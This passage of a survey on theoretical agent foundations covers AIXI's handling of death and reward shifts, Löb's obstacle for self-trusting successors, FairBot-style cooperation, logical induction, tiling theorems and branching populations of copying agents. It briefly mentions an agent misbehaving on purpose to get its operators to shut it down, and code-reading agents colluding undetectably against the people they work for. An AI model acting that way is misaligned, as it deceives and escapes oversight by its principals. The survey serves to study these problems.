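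Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* in which death is possible but not certain. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before giving it. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). Always taking the safe action has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking the risky action has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

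Adding a constant c to both rewards makes playing safe worth 1 + c and taking the risk worth (2 + c)/3, so the agent takes the risk whenever c is below −1/2. The constant counts only while the agent is alive, and the risky policy gives the agent a third of the expected discounted lifetime that the safe policy does. The constant therefore adds c to the value of the safe policy but only c/3 to the value of the risky one. If nothing could end the run, the constant would add the same amount to both policies and could not affect the choice.

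Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect as a safety device. An agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself to a dangerous level. Nobody would have to define in advance which behavior is dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a risk in itself and that giving it a fairly safe way to end itself would be difficult. Such an agent might also misbehave on purpose to make its operators shut it down.

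The sign of the rewards has caused similar trouble in practical systems. In imitation learning, a program works out a reward function from examples of expert behavior. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such programs, notes that many of the programs wrongly assigned a value of zero to states that end a run. In two of the tests, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the run early. Every step pays +1 in one test and −1 in the other. A program that tends to learn negative rewards will end early in both, so it appears to succeed in the −1 test and fail in the +1 test. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the opposite problem, "survival bias", in which an agent that never receives negative rewards may loop to collect more rewards and never finish its task.

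### A zero that means something

Copying has the same effect as living longer. Suppose the earlier program, which can stay single, fork or end, uses total weighting, and we subtract 5 from the payoff of each copy that exists.

| Act | Original total | Total after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Fork | 4 + 4 = 8 | (4 − 5) + (4 − 5) = −2 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 5 for each copy changes the order from fork, stay, end to stay, end, fork. The total falls by 5 if the program stays, by 10 if it forks and by nothing if it ends, because no copy is left. Subtracting more than 4 per copy puts ending above forking, and subtracting more than 6 puts it above staying too.

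Subtracting a constant can also change the ranking under average weighting if ending has a fixed value of 0. Subtracting 5 makes the averages 1 for staying and −1 for forking, so ending moves from last place to second. Subtracting 7 instead puts ending first.

This is consistent with Savage's result about affine rescaling, which concerns the utilities of whole outcomes. Subtracting 5 from all three totals, including the total for ending, gives 3 for forking, 1 for staying and −5 for ending, so the order stays the same. Shifting the payoff for each copy, or for each step of a life, can change the order when the choice affects how many copies or steps there will be.

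The zero of such a payoff therefore has a meaning, for steps of a life as well as for copies: it marks the level at which one more adds nothing. Moral philosophers need a similar level when they compare populations of different sizes. Adding up wellbeing makes thirty people at 4 better than ten people at 10, since 120 is more than 100. But if a life at 2 is the one that adds nothing, the totals measured from that level are 60 and 80, and the smaller population is better. In ethics, this level reflects a judgment about which lives are worth adding. A designer who picks a reward range for AIXI makes the same kind of judgment, perhaps without noticing. (A theory from 2021 restricts such judgments through a "monotonicity principle", under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not run.)

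### Learning only from survival

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of death from experience, which includes only survival. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in a risky environment with its belief in a safe twin of that environment. The twin produces the same percepts, but its probabilities at each step are scaled up to add up to 1, which removes the shortfall. They prove that AIXI's odds for the risky environment against its safe twin never rise, even if the risky one is real.

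Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds that the environment is risky by 1 − L. Suppose L, the chance that the risky environment kills the agent at each step, is 10 percent, and the odds start at 1 to 1. After 22 steps they are about 1 to 10, and after 44 steps about 1 to 100. If the environment is in fact risky, the agent's chance of dying at the next step is still 10 percent. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

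This confidence can be justified. If 100 agents start in the risky environment and 100 in the safe one, about one of the first group and all of the second will be alive after 44 steps. A survivor is therefore right to be about 99 percent sure that its environment is safe. But the survivor in the risky environment is badly wrong, and further experience will only make it more confident.

A further theorem is that AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it follows tends to 0 over time, whatever the true risk. This applies only to agents that never die. With a constant risk of 10 percent, almost none would survive long enough to get near this limit, so the step-by-step result is more informative about the agents that would actually exist.

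AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it can't tell an environment where jumping is fatal from one where jumping is safe, and it continues to believe that a jump might kill it. AIXI becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

### Ignorance instead of death

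All of this depends on interpreting the shortfall in probability as the agent's chance of dying. If the agent knows its environment, one can stipulate this interpretation, and Martin and colleagues point out that a semimeasure can represent any pattern of such chances. AIXI's shortfall comes from programs that stop producing output, and they need not stop when something destroys the agent. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two events tend to coincide.

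Destruction also need not produce a shortfall in probability. Orseau told Muehlhauser that even an agent outside its environment can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs, leaving it unable to act or receive information and reward. One could model this as an endless series of blank percepts whose probabilities still add up to 1.

Wyeth and Hutter came to this question by extending AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions, which assign a number to each whole history. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the designer has to decide what utility to give an incomplete one. If an incomplete history is interpreted as ending in the agent's death, the designer can assign it a utility, which need not be 0. The agent then maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way.

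Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is to treat the shortfall as ignorance. If AIXI assigns probability 0.6 to a light and 0.3 to darkness, the missing 0.1 could belong to either, so the probability of a light is between 0.6 and 0.7. The agent considers every way of assigning the missing probability to histories that continue forever, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. They prove that this gives the same values as the death reading when rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever.

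The readings give different results when rewards lie between −1 and 0. An agent that treats the shortfall as death values it at 0, the best result it can get. An agent that assumes the worst expects a reward of −1 forever, so it has no reason to seek the shortfall. Adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change this second agent's choices, because every history it considers lasts forever.

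A third option is to ignore programs that stop and scale up the remaining probabilities, as in the safe twin. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of the safe and risky actions, the three approaches give these values:

| Treatment of the shortfall | Safe | Risky | Safe, after subtracting 3 from each reward | Risky, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
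| Scaled up | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Only the agent that expects death changes its choice, from safe to risky. The worst-case agent chooses the risky action on both scales. The only rewards in this example are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow the risky action is a reward of 1 forever, which the safe action gives anyway.

The worst-case approach has a technical advantage: a program can often approximate its values from below ever more closely, which is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, though, that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The approach also depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. Adding 0 to the list would lower the risky policy's value from 4/3 to 2/3 and make the agent choose the safe policy, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

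## Building a successor one can trust, from 2013

An agent that expects to end can still reach its goals if it first builds a successor that shares them. It then has to decide whether to trust the successor, which is hard if the successor is smarter than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent design "tiles" if agents with that design would choose to give their successors the same design, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor.

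Self-modification raises the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, to an embedded agent, its future self is just another part of the environment. A program that rewrites itself is therefore also building a successor.

The agent can't work out what a smarter successor will do in every situation. If it could, it would already know the successor's best moves, and the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's technical research agenda illustrates it with military software. Engineers could use existing methods to check that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would constantly come up with strategies nobody had foreseen. They would have to base their trust in such a system on general facts about how it reasons.

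### What Löb's theorem rules out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that, like the Gödel machine, act only on proofs. Suppose an agent uses a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes arithmetic, and takes an act only if T proves that the act is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It doesn't know which acts the successor will take, but it knows that T will prove each of them safe. To conclude that they really will be safe, it needs the following principle for every act b:

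if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

This looks harmless, but T can't prove it in general. Write □P for "T proves P", and "T ⊢" for "T proves that". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

In words, if T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P is true," then T also proves P. So T can prove the agent's principle only for acts that it already proves safe. If T proved the principle for every act, it would also prove every act safe, including setting off a bomb in a city.

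The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves A, then T proves □A. If T proves both A and "if A then B", it proves B, and T can prove this fact about itself. T also proves that □A implies □□A. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P). Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves provides one.
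2. If T proves S, it also proves □S → P, and it proves □S. It therefore proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □S → □P.
3. By assumption, T ⊢ □P → P. Combining this with step 2 gives T ⊢ □S → P.
4. But S is equivalent to □S → P, so T ⊢ S.
5. Since T proves S, it proves □S, and step 3 then gives T ⊢ P.

If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T can't prove even that.

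The problem affects more than theorem provers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics that assume whatever an agent knows is true, or that it never believes a contradiction. Either assumption makes the logic inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like S. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

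### Each generation weaker than the last

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Take a base system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor as strong as itself, so the chain ends there. Combining all the numbered systems into one only makes the chain longer. An agent with the combined system can approve a successor that uses system number one million, but each successor after that must use a lower-numbered system than the one before.

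*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post about a MIRI workshop, describes an extreme consequence in which most agents with a strict safety rule would want to destroy themselves. If such an agent keeps running, its future self is a successor with the same system, and the agent can't prove that this successor will be safe.

The obstacle also affects whether an agent can trust its own earlier proofs. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, runs short of memory and writes only the result in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and concludes that T proves the theorem. It can't then conclude that the theorem is true unless it finds the proof again.

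### Ways around the obstacle

One response, suggested by Weaver (2013) in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, is to let the successor think but not act. The first agent then has to trust only the successor's claims to have proved things. For a program that modifies itself, this restriction could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code.

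Weaver also proposed that an agent should act on "T proves P" as if it were P, without adding P to its theorems, and treat "T proves that T proves P" the same way. An agent that follows this rule can use its notebook but can't approve a successor that acts on its own. For that case, Weaver offered a separate construction based on a nonstandard logic of what one may assert.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft gives two constructions for successors that act. Herreshoff's "waterfall" is an endless sequence of systems in which each can justify the next without any falling below a chosen strength. "Model polymorphism" lets an agent trust its unchanged self, but only for some of its goals. The agent can rely on an exact copy to make safe decisions later, but not on the copy's answer to the decision the agent faces now.

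### A task that is always left for later

An agent that trusts its successors too readily may never do anything. Suppose there is one agent for each day, forever, and a button that somebody has to press once. Each agent gets 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Each follows the rule "if I can prove that a later agent will press, I leave the button alone, and otherwise I press it". Today's agent reasons as follows:

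- Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will press it.
- I trust tomorrow's agent's proofs, so somebody will press the button after today.
- I can therefore leave it alone.

Every agent reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. The agents' system may be consistent, because there are always infinitely many days left on which somebody might press the button. But it is unsound, because it proves that somebody will press the button when nobody ever does.

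The waterfall fails in this way, as *Vingean Reflection* explains. Model polymorphism doesn't, and neither does a modified version called the "consistency waterfall".

| Proposal | What the agent can trust | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | An endless line of successors | It procrastinates, and wants to rewrite itself whenever it examines its code |
| Consistency waterfall | An endless line of successors, without procrastinating | It still wants to keep rewriting itself |
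| Model polymorphism | Its unchanged self on later decisions, without procrastinating | It can't rely on a copy's answer to its present decision |
| Acting on "T proves P" | Theorems it proved earlier | It can't approve a successor that acts on its own |

One objection is that nobody faces an infinite series of days. If there is a last day, the last agent presses the button because it has no successor to leave it to. Discounting also removes the paradox. If each day's delay makes the result worth 1 percent less, pressing today is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99. The paradox is therefore a poor prediction of how real machines would fail. It is better as a test of a way of reasoning. Each agent relies on the next to press the button and none does, so an agent that believes the button will be pressed has trusted its successors for a bad reason.

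The same fault can arise between copies. Suppose an agent facing a hard decision sees that a copy of itself took act a in the same situation. Since the copy takes only provably safe acts, the agent could save time by taking a too. A reader of *Vingean Reflection* objected that a reliable predictor could then tell the agent that it was about to take act a. The agent would conclude that a was safe and take it, whatever a was. In reply, the post's author added the condition that the copy must have made its decision without imitating anyone.

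### When the theorem produces cooperation

Löb's theorem can also help copies to cooperate. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Both programs search for a proof of P and cooperate if one exists, so □P → P holds. T can prove this from their code, so by Löb's theorem T also proves P.

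Such programs are easy to misjudge. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. It defects against everyone, although its definition sounds like that of a program that only retaliates. Critch and colleagues published an example in 2022 in which DIMCID cooperated with an opponent that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) corrects that example.

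DIMCID searches for a proof of a statement equivalent to "DIMCID defects or the opponent defects". Any proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this statement, so DIMCID's search would succeed and it would defect. Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID defects whatever the opponent does, as long as it can search for long enough proofs.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that agents that can read each other's code could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people can neither match nor detect.

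### Trusting one's later beliefs

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof breaks down at step 2, which requires an agent that believes A and "if A then B" to believe B as well. Suppose an agent "believes" whatever it gives a probability of at least 0.9. It may give 0.9 to both A and "if A then B" but only 0.8 to B, so it can believe the premises without believing the conclusion.

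Reasoning with probabilities still leaves some difficulties. Paul Christiano's proposed system of probabilistic reasoning has its own version of the procrastination paradox. An agent also needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, supplies one. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The usual standard is that nobody should be able to guarantee a profit by betting against the agent. That is too strict here, because a bookie who knows every consequence of the agent's beliefs could always profit from an agent that hasn't worked them out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require that no trader makes unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss, if the trader's computing time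 grows only polynomially. They showed how to compute prices that meet this standard.

One of the theorems in the 2016 paper concerns self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least p:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The sign ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as the inductor keeps running. The inequality is an approximate form of Reflection, the rule that Hedden rejected partly because people can expect to be drunk later. A logical inductor has more reason than a person to defer to its later self, because that self has followed the same procedure for longer. It can trust its later beliefs without being certain that they will all be true, so it doesn't need the principle that Löb's theorem forbids. But the result applies only in the long run and only to beliefs, not choices.

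### Tiling theorems for updateless agents

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in terms of choices. An agent at one decision point trusts a later decision point if, given the chance, it would not prefer to change what it will do there. They prove several tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT) and describe the results as mathematical sketches.

The simplest theorem covers agents that choose a whole policy at once, and it assumes that payoffs depend only on outward behavior. An agent may be penalized for walking east, but not for running on the wrong kind of processor. The theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because an environment could otherwise penalize agents just for keeping their design. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never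 strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single computation has settled every choice, leaving no later chooser for the agent to trust.

Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one act at a time, can have good reason to modify itself. In the paper's example, as in Tewolde and colleagues' game of left and right, an agent has to match a choice it has forgotten. Pressing a green button twice pays $10, pressing a red one twice pays $5 and a mismatch pays nothing. If the agent gives probability q to its second choice being red, it expects 5q from pressing red first and 10(1 − q) from pressing green, so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. If it could also force its second choice to be green, it would want to do that and press green first, which guarantees $10. One of the theorems excludes such cases by assuming that whenever another policy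 is at least as good overall, each of that policy's acts also looks at least as good on its own. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

Their main theorem replaces it with five narrower ones:

- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to, if it would take the later act anyway.
- *Limited Self-Modification*: each modification fixes the agent's act in exactly one other situation, and that act is not itself a modification.
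- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will take whichever act has the highest expected utility, though it need not know which act that is.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later act that looks best alone is also the best one to combine with its present choice.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects at least as much from "whatever later act is part of the best combination" as from the best combination it can name now.

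The proof compares making a modification with making none. By fairness, the modification is worth the same as its visible part together with the later act it forces. The best combination of a present and a later act is worth at least that much. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can do as well as the best combination by relying on its later self to take the later act in it. By Action Coordination, the later self does this by taking the act that looks best at the time, which the agent already knows it will do. The modification is therefore no better than making none.

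This agent doesn't have to predict its later act, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, but only barely. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which causes further difficulties. Modifications in this model only determine what the agent will do. They can't make it reason faster or better, which is the usual reason for building a successor.

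*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the chess-like assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, a modification can look at most ε better than making no change. The rest of the proof doesn't enlarge this error. Full tiling would still require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the modifications it could make.

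Combining UDT with logical induction might give a more realistic theorem, but an updateless agent acts on its starting beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it works out later, except when it has a reason not to. They illustrate the exception with a version of counterfactual mugging in which a predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should pay only if it gives heads a probability below 10/11. Ten heads in ten practice tosses raise that probability to 11/12, so it should refuse. But if the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should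 ignore the practice tosses and pay. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on a logical inductor's beliefs would produce this behavior and a tiling theorem.

The same definition of trust can apply between people and AI systems. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training program MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress.

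### Do proofs matter if agents don't use them?

The Löbian obstacle may look like a product of the logicians' chosen model, since practical AI systems don't wait for a proof before they act. In its agenda, MIRI answered this objection by defending formal logic as a starting point, because engineers often use it when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and a system about to create something smarter than itself might need similar confidence. The procrastination paradox also supports studying the proof case, since logicians found it there before it reappeared in Christiano's probabilistic system.

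Demski has since lost interest in the Löbian approach, which relies on proofs. In the comments on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 invitation to work on tiling, he explained that probabilistic results could be strong enough and that the solutions they needed were less suspicious. The objection is therefore right about Löb's theorem itself, which a probabilistic agent can escape. But the agent still has to rely on choices it can't foresee. In the 2025 theorem, this difficulty reappears as an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, and nobody has yet shown how a realistic agent could satisfy it.

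Proofs may also become more practical. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring programs that modify themselves to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this worth reconsidering. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of checking, because a checker that has a proof of P can accept P itself, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent had to approve proofs that nobody had yet written. The obstacle returns if a modification would replace the checker with another that is equally strong.

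## Learning when the learner multiplies, from 2021

Demski and colleagues' theorems concern one agent that relies on its own later choices. A program that copies itself has several successors at once, and each may learn different things. If the goal is a total summed over all units, ordinary mathematics can find the best plan even when the number of units changes. Vanessa Kosoy studied the harder problem of what a single copy can learn about its world from its own memories.

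### Adding up over every unit

In a branching Markov decision process, one unit can turn into any number of units, including none. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a large computing job. The job can run whole on the main server, which takes 8 hours, or be split into three small tasks, which adds 1 hour for splitting and merging. A small task takes 1.6 hours on a reliable server. On an unreliable server it takes 1 hour, but 40 percent of the time the server crashes and the task has to start again. The aim is to minimize the total running time of all the tasks.

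Let x(q) be the lowest expected total cost that starts from one unit of type q. Then

x(q) = min over acts a of { c(q, a) + Σ P(α | q, a) · [x(α₁) + x(α₂) + …] }.

Here c(q, a) is the cost of the act itself, α is a list of units that may replace the old one, and P(α | q, a) is the probability of that list. The list always has one member in an ordinary Markov decision process, but it can have several in a branching process. The formula adds up the future costs of all the units on the list, and adds nothing if the list is empty.

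A small task takes an expected x = 1 + 0.4x, or about 1.67 hours, on the unreliable server and 1.6 hours on a reliable one. The best plan is therefore to split the job and use reliable servers, for an expected total of 1 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.8 hours. Hahn and colleagues then let urgent tasks interrupt the reliable servers. Each small task there has a 30 percent chance of being interrupted. An interruption takes 0.1 hours and has a 30 percent chance of setting off two more, so its expected time, including any further interruptions, is y = 0.1 + 0.3 × 2y, or 0.25 hours. This raises the expected time on a reliable server to 1.675 hours, which makes the unreliable server slightly better. If each interruption had at least a 50 percent chance of setting off two more, the expected total time for interruptions would be infinite.

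Hahn and colleagues prove that the lowest cost for a group is the sum of the lowest costs for its members, and that one fixed act for each type of unit is enough to achieve it. The controller can therefore deal with one unit and all its descendants before turning to the next, without raising the total cost. This assumes that the units do not affect one another and that every act has a positive cost. The controller doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. After each act, it can add the observed cost to its current estimates for the new units and use the sum to correct its estimate for the old one. Hahn and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the right values as long as the controller keeps trying every act on every type.

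The idea is much older than this learning method. Pliska (1976), in *Optimization of Multitype Branching Processes*, showed that maximizing the expected reward of a branching population is equivalent to a generalized Markov decision problem. The generalization replaces the usual probabilities of a unit's next state, which add up to 1, with expected numbers of offspring, which can add up to more.

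A program that can stay single, fork or end fits this framework well if it uses total weighting, since those options are lists of one, two and zero successors. But the controller in these models is outside the population, sees every unit and optimizes only an expected sum. A copied agent may differ in each of these ways.

### When every unit has the same luck

Whether units are lucky together or separately does not affect an expected sum, but it greatly affects how a population grows. Suppose each unit lasts for one step and leaves either 1 or 3 successors, with probability 1/2 each. If every unit has its own draw, a large population almost exactly doubles at each step. If a single draw decides for everyone, the population either stays the same size or triples. In ten steps it typically triples five times, which multiplies it by 3⁵ = 243, whereas doubling ten times multiplies it by 1,024.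 With the shared draw, the population typically grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per step, even though each unit faces the same odds in both cases.

The *expected* size after ten steps is 1,024 times the original in both cases, because the shared draw occasionally produces a very large population. Ten triplings in a row, for example, would multiply it by 59,049. But after ten steps, the population with the shared draw has only a 17 percent chance of being larger than the one that doubles. After a hundred steps, the chance is about 1 in 300.

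Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, used this difference to work out which attitude to risk natural selection would favor. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the resulting rule. Evolution favors the type with the highest value of

Σ π(s) · ln m(s), summed over all environments s,

where π(s) is the probability of an environment that affects everyone, such as a hard winter, and m(s) is the average number of offspring in that environment. Separate luck enters the rule only through the average m(s). Shared luck enters through the logarithm, which penalizes variation.

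| What each unit leaves | Average per unit | Typical growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 at even odds, separate draws | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 at odds of 55 to 45, separate draws | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 or 3 at even odds, one shared draw | 2 | 1.73 |

A population with a dependable average of 1.9 therefore outgrows one whose members share a draw with an average of 2. This is odd because a single unit has a 50 percent chance of three successors under the shared draw and only a 45 percent chance under the separate one, with nothing to make up for the difference. Robson points out that the favored type may choose a gamble that is worse for the single unit, and that its choices do not satisfy the expected utility theorem.

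They violate the theorem only if an outcome is defined as what happens to one unit rather than to the whole population. When outcomes are defined for the whole population, the rule maximizes ordinary expected utility, with the logarithm of growth as the utility function. Similarly, in Dai's vaccine game, the independence axiom failed for each copy's own results but held for whole worlds.

Robson's result also does not show that a program ought to prefer separate luck. A program that wants as many copies as possible on average should be indifferent between the two draws in the example, and should choose the shared draw over a guaranteed 1.9. It will then usually end up with far fewer copies than a program that maximizes the expected logarithm of that number. Evolution explains why we would mostly meet the second kind of program, but it does not show that its preferences are better.

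Shared luck also gives identical agents a reason to randomize. In an example that Robson takes from Cooper and Kaplan, winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. White animals survive only snowy winters, and dark ones survive only clear winters. Any type that is always the same color eventually dies out. But if each animal of a type turns white with probability 1/2, about half of a large population survives every winter.

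In another of Robson's examples, based on work by Bergstrom, the best odds are uneven. Squirrels store nuts for either a long winter or a short one. Gathering enough for a long winter is dangerous, and only half of the squirrels that try it survive the fall, compared with three quarters of those that prepare for a short winter. If long winters have a probability of 1 in 100, a squirrel has a 74 percent chance of surviving if it prepares for a short winter and a 50 percent chance if it prepares for a long one. But a type that always prepares for a short winter will die out in the first long one. Each squirrel of the fastest-growing type has a 3 percent chance of preparing for a long winter. The squirrels that do so are less likely to survive themselves, but they allow their type to survive long winters.

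Later work disputes how general the penalty for shared luck is. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) discusses a result by Robatto and Szentes, who found no penalty in models where populations grow continuously. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two compare the risk with different averages. Growing by a factor of 1 or 3 is the same as growing continuously at a rate of 0 or about 1.10 per step. A population that switches between these rates does as well as one that grows at the average rate of 0.55, or a factor of 1.73 per step. It does worse than one that grows by the average factor of 2.

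Robson and Samuelson also show that a difference between shared and separate luck returns, even for continuous rates, when reproduction depends on age. If individuals can't reproduce until a certain age and share their luck in fertility after that, the population grows more slowly than it would at the average fertility. The importance of shared luck for programs therefore depends on details such as how long a new copy has to wait before it can copy itself.

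### What a random robot remembers

So far only an outside observer has done the counting. Now suppose the units are robots that remember all their past draws, and each new robot inherits its predecessor's memories. With separate draws, a robot picked at random from a late population will remember leaving 3 successors in about three quarters of its draws, although only half of all draws give 3, because a draw of 3 leaves three times as many robots to remember it as a draw of 1. With a shared draw, every robot has the same memories, and typically about half of them will be of leaving 3 successors.

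Kosoy studied this kind of selection in a model called an *anthropic Markov decision process*, which has finitely many states and acts. An act turns a robot in a given state into any number of robots, each with its own state, possibly at random. Each robot remembers its history of states and acts and is rewarded for that history, with later rewards discounted. The aim is a high expected score for a robot picked at random from a late population. The model therefore covers Yudkowsky's lottery, in which a program copies itself if it wins.

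Kosoy's simplest example has no choices in it. A robot in state s₀ turns into one robot in s₁. A robot in s₁ turns into two robots, one in s₀ and one in s₁. The population starts with one robot in s₀, so after one step every robot remembers s₀s₁. After that, some remember going back to s₀ and others remember staying in s₁:

| Step | Robots | Share whose history begins s₀s₁s₀ | Share whose history begins s₀s₁s₁ |
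|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

The share of robots that remember s₀s₁s₀ falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in one step, even though no robot forgets anything and the past does not change. It falls because the robot in s₁ splits and the robot in s₀ does not.

This is a problem for an ordinary learner, which looks for one hypothesis that gives a fixed probability to each possible sequence of observations. The hypothesis must give s₀s₁s₀ a probability of 1/2 to match the robots at step 2, but 1/3 to match them at step 3. Kosoy worried that the apparent odds could keep shifting like this, so that a robot would never settle on a correct account of its world.

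In this example they do settle, at about 0.38 and 0.62. Kosoy later noticed that there is a general formula for processes with a finite number of states and only one act, provided that robots can eventually get from any state to any other. For a robot in state s, the experienced probability that the next state is t is

S(t | s) = N(t | s) · η(t) / Σ N(t′ | s) · η(t′), summed over all states t′.

N(t | s) is the expected number of robots in state t that one robot in state s turns into. The weight η(t) measures how many descendants a robot in state t will have in the long run, compared with robots in other states. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights are the solution of

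Σ N(t | s) · η(t) = λ · η(s), summed over all states t,

where λ is the factor by which the population eventually grows at each step. A standard result about matrices, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, guarantees a positive solution that is unique up to its scale. The scale has no effect, because it cancels out of the formula.

In the example, λ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and a robot in s₁ eventually has about 1.618 times as many descendants as one in s₀. A robot in s₁ turns into one robot in s₀ and one in s₁, so the experienced probability of staying in s₁ is 1.618/(1 + 1.618), or about 0.62.

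The formula uses expected numbers, so it describes the actual shares in a large population only if the robots draw separately. For the draws of 1 or 3, it gives a draw of 3 a probability of 3/4. With separate draws, this is the share of memories in the population that are of a 3. If the robots all share one draw, the formula counts robots across different possible worlds, as a thirder would, whereas a halfer would say 1/2.

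### Odds that depend on later acts

Once the robots have a choice of acts, even this kind of description can fail. In Kosoy's second example there are two states and three acts:

| Act | Robot in s₀ | Robot in s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a | becomes two robots in s₀ | stays one robot in s₁ |
| b | stays one robot in s₀ | becomes two robots in s₁ |
| c | moves to s₀ or s₁ with probability 1/2 each | moves to s₀ or s₁ with probability 1/2 each |

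One population of robots follows the policy c, a, c, a and so on, and the other follows c, b, c, b. In both, about half of the robots land in s₀ whenever they take act c. But in the first population, those that land in s₀ then double, so two thirds of the robots will remember landing there. In the second, those that land in s₁ double, so only one third will remember landing in s₀. The experienced probability of getting from c to s₀ is therefore 2/3 or 1/3, depending on what the robots do *after* they land.

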